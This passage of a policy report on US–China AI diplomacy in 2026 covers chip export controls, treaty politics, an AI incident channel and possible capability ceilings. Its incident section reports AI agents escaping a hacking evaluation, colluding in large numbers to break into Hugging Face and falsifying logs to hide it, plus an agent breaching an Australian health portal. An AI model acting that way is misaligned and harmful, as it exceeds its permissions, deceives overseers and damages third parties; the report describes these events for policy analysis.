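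The record on cheating is mixed. Moscow largely kept the launcher limits that American satellites could check, but it broke the ban on germ weapons, which had no inspections. That suggests an unverified AI treaty would be unsafe, but it doesn't show that a verified one would fail. As evidence on China's own record, Dodge and Hochberg mainly cite trade agreements. A closer comparison is the promise Xi and Barack Obama made in September 2015 not to support the cyber theft of commercial secrets, which had no means of verification. Known Chinese intrusions fell around that time, although the decline had begun the year before. By late 2018, a senior American intelligence official said China was breaking the promise.

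Dodge and Hochberg have better evidence that Chinese buyers get around American rules. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 tender documents found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. These cases make hidden compute a concern for any treaty. But China never agreed to the American controls, so evading them is different from violating a treaty China has signed.

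The Chinese accusation has support in American policy. The Action Plan seeks dominance, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves argue for "asymmetric controls" that would restrict China but not the United States. But the American government has not proposed a cap that might preserve the gap. The Trump administration doesn't want to limit American labs, and it already restrains Chinese labs without a treaty.

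### Chip controls up to November 2026

American controls have changed direction several times:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 | Limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for chip exports worldwide; never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China |
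| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese-owned companies need licences in other countries too |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the early export rules were meant to stop China buying advanced chips or making chips "critical for military advantage". The January 2026 policy was looser, but it capped shipments of a chip to China at half the amount sold for use in the United States and required an independent laboratory to test every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). BIS said the Chinese buyer also had to screen its customers.

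The May guidance clarified an existing rule (Quartz, 2026), but FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, found it weak. Companies that had bought chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice, and the guidance included no new means of enforcement.

The rule that BIS announced on 16 November targets rented computing. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

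990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units,

so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750, citing TechCrunch.

At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about five months to do the computation that trained DeepSeek-R1, and more than 50 years to match the estimated training run of Grok 4. The threshold therefore leaves Chinese companies room for modest projects but puts frontier training in foreign data centres under American control. Companies can apply for licences, which BIS will review case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

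The rule's legal basis is unclear. BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which the law firm takes as a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

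#### Effects on other countries

The rule affects countries outside the rivalry. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is American and the supplier reports monthly to BIS. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list, with an exception for approved companies. A data centre that already owns its chips may need American permission to take on a Chinese customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

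China calls this long-arm jurisdiction, and third countries may object for their own reasons to asking Washington whom they can serve. Some are also tightening their own oversight. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Exporters must now keep records of who owns and uses the computing they supply abroad. Inspectors would need much of this information under a compute agreement, but it goes to Washington, and Beijing receives no information in return.

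### Whether the controls help or hurt a deal

By keeping the United States ahead, export controls could let American companies slow down and take more time for safety. Some evidence indicates that the controls slow China, including the report that Z.ai delayed releases because it lacked chips. But Trump and Bessent want to keep the lead, and American companies can't use it to slow down if the government refuses to let it shrink.

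The advantage is also likely to shrink. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that control over the main bottlenecks has a half-life of five to ten years. If that control faded steadily, between a fifth and a third of it would be gone within three years. Bessent said China had placed few orders for H200s because it was developing competing chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The controls give Beijing a stronger reason to develop its own chips, although it would probably want a domestic chip industry anyway.

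The case that the controls give Washington bargaining power rests largely on the Shenzhen summit. Washington issued the November rule three days before Trump met Xi, who nevertheless gave him an unusually warm welcome. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought China badly needed to stop further controls and should hold off on restricting rare earths, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. This suggests that Beijing cares enough about the controls to give something up for relief. There is no public sign that it offered to limit its AI development.

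China also has leverage. It dominates the supply of rare earths, and it had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that suspension was due to expire in late November. Each government can therefore punish the other, but neither has enough power to dictate terms.

The controls may also convince Beijing that talks are a trap. China's Commerce Ministry said the November rule went against understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* that the dispute might affect the first official AI dialogue, due that week. New restrictions just before a meeting on cooperation give Chinese officials good reason to wonder whether signing anything would bring relief.

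Not all Chinese observers see a coordinated plan. Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Washington, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. This explanation is less sinister than a coordinated plan, but it is no more encouraging, because a president who cannot control his own departments may be unable to keep a promise on chips.

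The talks went ahead anyway, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its official summary. So the controls have not prevented modest agreements. Their effect on a cap or a pause is unknown, because neither government has proposed one. There is better evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers than that they make China more willing to accept limits.

### Delivery in a divided Washington

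A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, with at least 54 Senate seats and two races still undecided. Even if they won both races and all 56 Democrats voted in favour, a treaty would need 11 Republican votes. Jimmy Carter couldn't get SALT II through the Senate in 1979, although his party controlled it.

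The United States can join some agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Congress approved SALT I's Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each house, though today opponents could usually force a 60-vote threshold in the Senate. A president can also make some agreements alone, but a successor can drop them just as easily. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way, but it is unsettled whether a data centre counts as an armament.

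Signing an agreement would not by itself allow the US government to stop a company's training run. That would probably take new legislation. In *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Revell (2026) expects the midterm results to bring more scrutiny of AI companies but notes that Trump can still veto bills. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September doesn't give the government this power either, since Trump described it only as "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026).

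Gains by Democrats in Congress could help or hinder an agreement. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which would make it easier for the United States to deliver restraint on its side. Other Democrats are preparing to demand stricter chip controls, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group. Those controls would make China harder to persuade, and a president would find it difficult to trade them away if they were written into law.

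Companies have limited influence despite their money and access. Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that technology billionaires and corporate groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars in the midterms on Republican candidates who supported large data centres. The Republicans lost both chambers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, and the November rule appeared days after he resigned. The timing suggests that he had helped to delay it, although officials had been working on such a rule for some time. Companies also want different things, as Nvidia profits from selling more chips while Anthropic's chief executive wants tighter controls.

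### The party-state's control over Chinese companies

Beijing has fewer formal obstacles than Washington, where treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. China's legislature does not block treaties that the party leadership wants, and Xi would not need a legislative vote to halt frontier training. The government can also act against companies quickly. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register many of their services and pass security assessments.

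His government would still be restraining companies that its own economic plan depends on. Dozens of developers and many local governments compete for AI business, and officials whose careers depend on growth may be slow to report a breach. Acting quickly against one famous company is also easier than continuously supervising every large data centre.

The Chinese government's control over its laboratories also makes its promises harder to believe. It could publicly order a laboratory to stop work and secretly order it to continue, and Chinese courts and newspapers are unlikely to expose this. In the United States, employees, journalists and a hostile Congress make a secret programme riskier, though not impossible. But American elections give Beijing a different reason for doubt, because it could sign an agreement with Trump and find in 2029 that his successor wants to withdraw.

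## What governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to set up a way of warning each other about accidents, and to keep humans in charge of certain military decisions. They had not agreed to limit how capable an AI system either could build. The commitments they did make are not legally binding, and some are known only from one side's account of a conversation.

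| Occasion | Who agreed | What they promised | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To study shared risks and write their own safety policies | Limits, inspections, deadlines |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | US and Chinese officials | Nothing beyond the exchange of views itself | A joint statement, a date for a second round |
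| Lima meeting, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | To keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Other military uses of AI, any check |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | To hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments | An agenda, a date |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A dialogue with an exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | A threshold, staff, verification |
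| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | By the American account, "guardrails" and human involvement in major military operations | A definition of either, a joint text |

### From Bletchley to Lima

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023 accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each country remained free to decide what to do about them. On the second day, the United States, Britain, several other governments and the leading companies also backed official testing of new models. China signed the declaration but did not join the testing plan, which was the summit's main practical step.

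The United States and China divided further at later summits. China did not sign the ministerial statement at Seoul in May 2024, although the Chinese developer now called Z.ai made the same safety commitments there as its Western competitors. At Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Joe Biden.

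Biden and Xi were more definite in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave anything up, since neither had proposed to hand that decision to a machine. Erica Lonergan, a Columbia University scholar of cyber conflict, describes in War on the Rocks how AI could still push leaders toward nuclear war while they formally control the decision. An early-warning system might report an attack that is not happening, or a planning tool might favour the more escalatory options. By her account, Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, because of a false report that an AI system had produced. The Lima statement would not have covered that case.

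### Two versions of the September agreement

AI was a minor subject when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned technology competition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) began with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. The promise of an AI dialogue became public two days later, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered a question at a daily briefing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

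On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Bessent wanted the relationship to move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

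Four days later, as the summit in Washington began, Trump said he expected superintelligence to be a big topic but wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), quoting Bloomberg).

The two governments then published separate accounts. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as Lonergan quotes it, the two countries would establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026, and would form a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. In the Chinese account, which she also quotes, the two countries "can" keep talking about AI, including its dangers and advantages, and work together against its abuse. China also stated that AI must stay under human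 control. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese summaries of the September and November meetings kept the word AI. A column in The Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), takes the new name as a sign that both governments now treat frontier AI as a matter of strategic stability, much like nuclear command. Trump's own explanation is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The name matters mainly because someone will have to decide whether an "SI incident" means a failure of any AI system or only of the most powerful ones.

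The U.S. and Chinese governments have not said publicly when they would use their AI channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that no public statement named who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

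### What an incident notice would have to do

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these gaps matter. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when some escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers around the world share models and data. In August, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. VOA, citing Reuters, noted that the agents also tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs.

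OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, also from August, and press coverage of it give the dates. If the channel had existed, Washington could have told Beijing roughly this:

| Date | What happened | What a truthful notice could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | That an intrusion had occurred |
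| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | The likely source, and the steps to contain it |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports | The number of agents, their methods and their apparent motive |

Even with an instant hotline, Washington could not have named the source until nine days after the attack began. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese investigators would have found altered logs and skilled intruders, perhaps working from American servers. They might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency. Beijing would have been the first to know that something was wrong, so the hotline would have to let the victim ask questions as well as let the country responsible admit its role. Washington would then need a way to ask every large AI company whether its systems were involved and get an answer within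 hours.

The consultant Paul Triolo considers domestic incident reporting a precondition for the channel, but the existing reporting rules are poorly suited to this purpose. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. If the Hugging Face breach met the law's definition, which is doubtful because nobody was hurt, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report it. The report would have gone to a state emergency office, which does not conduct relations with China. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident, but they are written for incidents on an operator's own network and may not cover a laboratory whose agents attack someone else's.

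The governments would also have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The specialists VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds, and the July breach meets only some of them. Triolo's likely trigger, a break-in by an agent in either country, would oblige Washington to tell Beijing even about an accident between two American companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard they would probably have ignored the breach, although it was the year's clearest warning about what such agents can do. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The laboratory can tell the two apart because it knows what it told its agents to do, but the victim sees an intrusion in both cases.

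A low threshold would produce many notices, most of them trivial, and each would reveal something about the sender's systems. A useful notice would have to include which systems the agents reached, whether any agents were still running, and how to recognise them. These details could also reveal an unrepaired software flaw or what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well both sides protect such information. He expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the safety institutes that already test models.

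The government receiving a notice would also have to decide whether to believe it. A state caught spying could claim that an experiment had escaped, and other governments might not believe a state that had suffered a real accident. Neither government has proposed a way to check a notice. OpenAI did let outsiders examine the July breach, which is probably the best available example to follow, but their findings came 37 days after the company had identified its own agents as the likely attackers, and a crisis between two nuclear powers could be over by then.

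A bilateral channel would also leave out some affected countries. Australia, which is not part of the US–China arrangement, later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

### What came out of Shenzhen

In a speech nine days before the November meeting, Bessent said the talks would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. The specialists who spoke to VOA had set an even lower bar for success, which was a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices.

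Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its rules on rented computing power. Trump then told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what that meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) nevertheless presented this as an agreement. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

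In the Chinese summary, which Global Times (2026) reported from Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The summary contains no guardrails. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted a television interview that Trump gave in Shenzhen and was not a record of joint commitments. The official texts therefore do not support the claim that the two countries agreed on minimum guardrails. At most, the evidence shows that the two presidents told each other they favored having guardrails.

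Bessent's account of the military understanding has a similar weakness. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told CNBC both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule is stricter. Many warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile without a sailor approving each shot. If such a gun used AI, the first rule would forbid it from firing this way, but the second probably would not. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. It also notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge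 of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), they restated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* lists strategic stability, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations among the declaration's subjects, but not AI.

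It is unclear whether officials held the AI exchange they had promised for November. The presidents discussed AI, and the White House could count that as the exchange, but neither the Chinese summary nor press accounts of Trump's remarks mention a separate session. According to VOA, the incident channel was still not working just before the summit, and warnings depended largely on senior officials contacting each other directly. On the day of the meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the channel as something the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore". That is weaker than the American text of September, which presented it as settled.

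Their next chance is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to the Russian newspaper report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). On 4 December he said only that China and Russia would be represented in some way (myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* (2026)). Neither Washington nor Beijing had announced an AI agreement for Miami by then.

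### Confidence-building instead of arms control

Lonergan considers the September measures confidence-building rather than arms control, because they restrain neither country. She thinks confidence-building suits rivals who want to win a contest but both fear starting a war by accident.

Her evidence comes from the Cold War and after. The United States used its hotline to Moscow during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, so that neither superpower would misread the other's moves. In 1987 the two governments added permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. A channel that starts with a narrow purpose can therefore gain staff and new duties over decades.

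These examples offer only limited encouragement for an AI channel, because in each of the hotline cases a leader was explaining a deliberate move or complaining about the other side's. A government reporting an AI incident would often have to admit fault, which is harder. A closer precedent is a 1971 US–Soviet agreement that required each side to report immediately any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Both sides knew what a nuclear detonation was, but the United States and China have no common definition of an AI incident.

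China's record with hotlines is another reason for caution. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers, and China declined. If China uses silence to show displeasure, the channel could fail in the crises it is meant for. Lonergan accepts that voluntary measures are easy to abandon. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. But she sees some value even in measures that are later abandoned, because a rival that stops complying gives early warning that something has changed.

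Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows, though he agrees that talking could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. The outcome in Shenzhen supports his pessimism so far. It included a broader statement about military AI than the one Biden obtained in Lima, but nobody has published it as a joint text. However, Trump went from wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" to announcing joint guardrails within two months, which suggests that the limit is not fixed. If officials turn those guardrails into written rules, McGuire will have been too pessimistic.

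### What other states have asked for

Days before Xi's September visit, 22 political leaders from 20 other countries and the European Union put forward a much more ambitious proposal at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Tribune's column lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries. The signatories want companies to publish safety protocols, backed by mandatory testing and outside review. They want governments to build common standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also want the UN to consider a body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross a capability threshold.

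The Call includes most of what the US–China texts lack, but it does not bind the countries where most frontier developers work. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain did not sign it.

Those four governments did join an American initiative two months later. In mid-November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which VOA describes as a shared security framework for AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates signed too, having already signed the Call, so working with Washington on chips did not prevent a country from asking for controls on frontier models. Beijing objected to "exclusive groupings" and has been promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization,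 which India has declined to join.

The Tribune's columnist fears that a dialogue about strategic stability could become an attempt by two powers to set rules for everyone else. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press that an AI warning mechanism would set a precedent other countries might follow. Both predictions assume that the two governments will make real use of the channel. At present other states have more reason to worry that they won't, since an agent that escapes from an American or Chinese laboratory could do damage anywhere.

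India has a separate concern that rules for frontier AI could freeze the present gap between countries. Beijing has made a similar complaint about American proposals, and the Call acknowledges the problem.

#### The United Nations

The UN has produced more advice than obligations. In 2024 the United States and China each supported a General Assembly resolution that the other had drafted. China's was on building AI capacity in poorer countries, and the American one was on safe and trustworthy AI systems. In August 2025 the Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence but cannot regulate. When the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to oppose them. The panel has since said that the Hugging Face breach exposed the "unravelling" of existing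 safeguards.

#### The military summits

A separate series of summits deals with responsible use of AI by armed forces. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries accepted a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and the United States and China both declined. Nine months later, Bessent presented human control of military AI as an important result of Trump's trip. The two governments seem more willing to accept such a principle from each other, in words they can interpret for themselves, than in a document that dozens of other countries helped write.

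### Why the talks came when they did

The timing of US-China talks gives little support to the idea that parity leads rivals to negotiate. The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, just after China's lag had peaked at about 14 months by Epoch AI's measure. In January 2025, DeepSeek's r1 convinced many Americans that China had caught up, but Trump and Xi did not agree to a dialogue until 16 months later. The change of president in Washington may account for some of that delay.

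Rough parity helps explain why the United States is talking to China, but not why the talks began in 2026. Bessent called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", and Berkowitz sees the September agreement as an admission that China is serious competition. The United States would have less reason to set up a special channel with a country whose laboratories were years behind.

Alarming incidents better explain what the agreement contains. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, investigators published their findings in late August, and within a month the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents. In mid-September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the summit's agenda to fears of catastrophic risk. Trump announced guardrails in November amid growing technology outages in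 the United States, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. But the breach cannot have started the process, because he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue in May, two months before it happened.

Trade diplomacy best explains the timing. Every US–China step on AI in 2026 came at or just before a meeting between the presidents, and trade was a main subject each time. The Treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for the economy negotiated the incident channel, and in the same weekend of talks they put a new Board of Trade into operation. An AI dialogue gives both leaders something to announce without requiring either side to make a concession on tariffs. As early as July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported that the American hosts were cutting back the G20 agenda and treating the summit as a setting for the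 two presidents.

The wish for an easy announcement doesn't fully explain the AI talks either, because leaders could have announced a deal on soybeans instead. The incidents probably explain why they chose AI. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, and that will test the two motives better than anything in 2026. If the truce collapses and officials keep building the incident channel, fear of accidents will look like the stronger motive. If the AI talks stop too, they were mostly a by-product of the trade negotiations.

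## Terms that a leader and a close follower could both accept

A limit on development could change whether the United States or China is ahead in frontier AI, unlike anything the two countries agreed in 2026. If both froze their systems today, China would stay second until the freeze ended. If the agreement let China catch up first, the United States would give up its lead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing are also the most likely to make a deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment".

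Cold War precedents may not reassure the follower. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Six kinds of terms for a six-month gap

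Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some index and the follower's scores 93. If each gains 14 points a year, about the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, the follower is six months behind. After a year without an agreement, the scores would be 114 and 107. An agreement could change that in several ways:

| Terms | Scores after a year | What inspectors would check | If the limits end |
|---|---|---|---|
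| Freeze both where they stand | 100 and 93 | That neither side trains a stronger model | The leader restarts 7 points ahead |
| One ceiling, at the leader's level | 100 and 100 | That neither side goes above 100 | They start level, but the side with more compute probably pulls ahead |
| Fixed ratio of compute | Depends on the ratio and the total | Every large stock of chips, including rented ones | Each side adds chips as fast as it can |
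| Limits on the most dangerous uses | 114 and 107 | How armed forces and agencies use their models | The dangerous uses return; the race never stopped |
| Shared access or benefits | 114 and 107, but the follower can use the leader's model | That the follower gets the real model and its promised share | The follower loses access but keeps what it has learned |
| Joint laboratory | The same for both | That neither side runs a secret programme at home | Both leave with the same knowledge and different amounts of compute |

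A freeze favours the leader, while a single ceiling favours the follower. If the ceiling were set at the leader's current level of 100, the follower would need six months at full speed to reach it, or about a year if catching up gets harder as there is less left to copy. With a higher ceiling, the leader could keep its advantage for a while. If the ceiling were 107, the leader would reach it in six months and the follower in 12.

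The ceiling could also rise. If it went up by 7 points a year, half the normal pace, a follower at full speed would draw level after one year, at 107. If it went up by 10.5 points a year, that would take two years. In general,

time to parity = gap / (follower's speed − ceiling's speed).

The two governments would then be negotiating the date of parity rather than who stays second. That date would be uncertain because the follower advances partly by copying the leader. If a slower leader left less to copy and the follower gained only 10 points a year, parity under the half-speed ceiling would take two years and four months.

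A treaty that fixed the ratio of the two sides' compute would let both keep improving. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese labs recover about half of it by distilling American models. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling contributes equally, each adds 3.25 months. At a ratio of 4 to 1, compute would give a lead of 6.5 months, which distillation would cut to just over three months. The United States could therefore give up three-quarters of its compute, or let China quadruple its own, and still expect to keep half its current lead. The follower might resent a treaty that recorded its inferiority as a number, as Japan came to resent its naval ratio.

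Limits on dangerous uses don't weaken either side's position, so both governments can accept human control over major military operations. But these limits do little about accidents during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a rule about military use would not have covered them.

Access to the leader's models would give the follower their capability but not independence, since the leader could switch the service off. The leader would risk helping the follower copy its models. Sharing income would avoid the risk of copying, and it may matter more than sharing models if AI makes economies grow very fast. If two equal economies grew by 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years, so equality in models would not preserve the balance of power for long.

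In a joint laboratory, the leader gives up the most at the start, because the follower gets its methods at once. In return, neither side has to fear the other's official programme. Goldstein and Salib proposed one in 2025 to avoid relying on promises to share models. Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the alternatives to their own plan, but reject them all, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. That objection applies to any plan that allows development to continue. A joint laboratory would at least remove one reason to hurry, but it would also put both countries' best work in one place, where either could take it home if relations collapsed.

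A slowly rising ceiling looks like the easiest limit on capability for both sides to accept, because the leader stays ahead for a time and the follower can expect to catch up. Such a ceiling would still be a loss for a government that wants to stay ahead indefinitely, as the Trump administration says it does.

### Plan A

Plan A is the fullest proposal for a rising ceiling. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced the plan, calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In its scenario the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, gives these terms:

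- The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, and auditors in the factories check where the chips go.
- They trace existing chips through sales records and the size and power use of data centres, then move them to licensed sites that the other side can audit.
- Companies from both countries keep training and selling models under one ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount.
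- Everyone in the world can use the resulting models. Other countries that follow the rules get data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model). Outsiders could then check safety claims, and Chinese developers would learn American methods, which would bring parity sooner.

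Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project considers China's agreement plausible because China shares the fear of losing control and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. There is less reason to expect American agreement. In the scenario, repeated alarms convince Washington that it has lost control of events, but the scenario also assumes that the United States makes only good decisions. That assumption leaves open Friedman's objection, which is about whether Washington would give up its lead.

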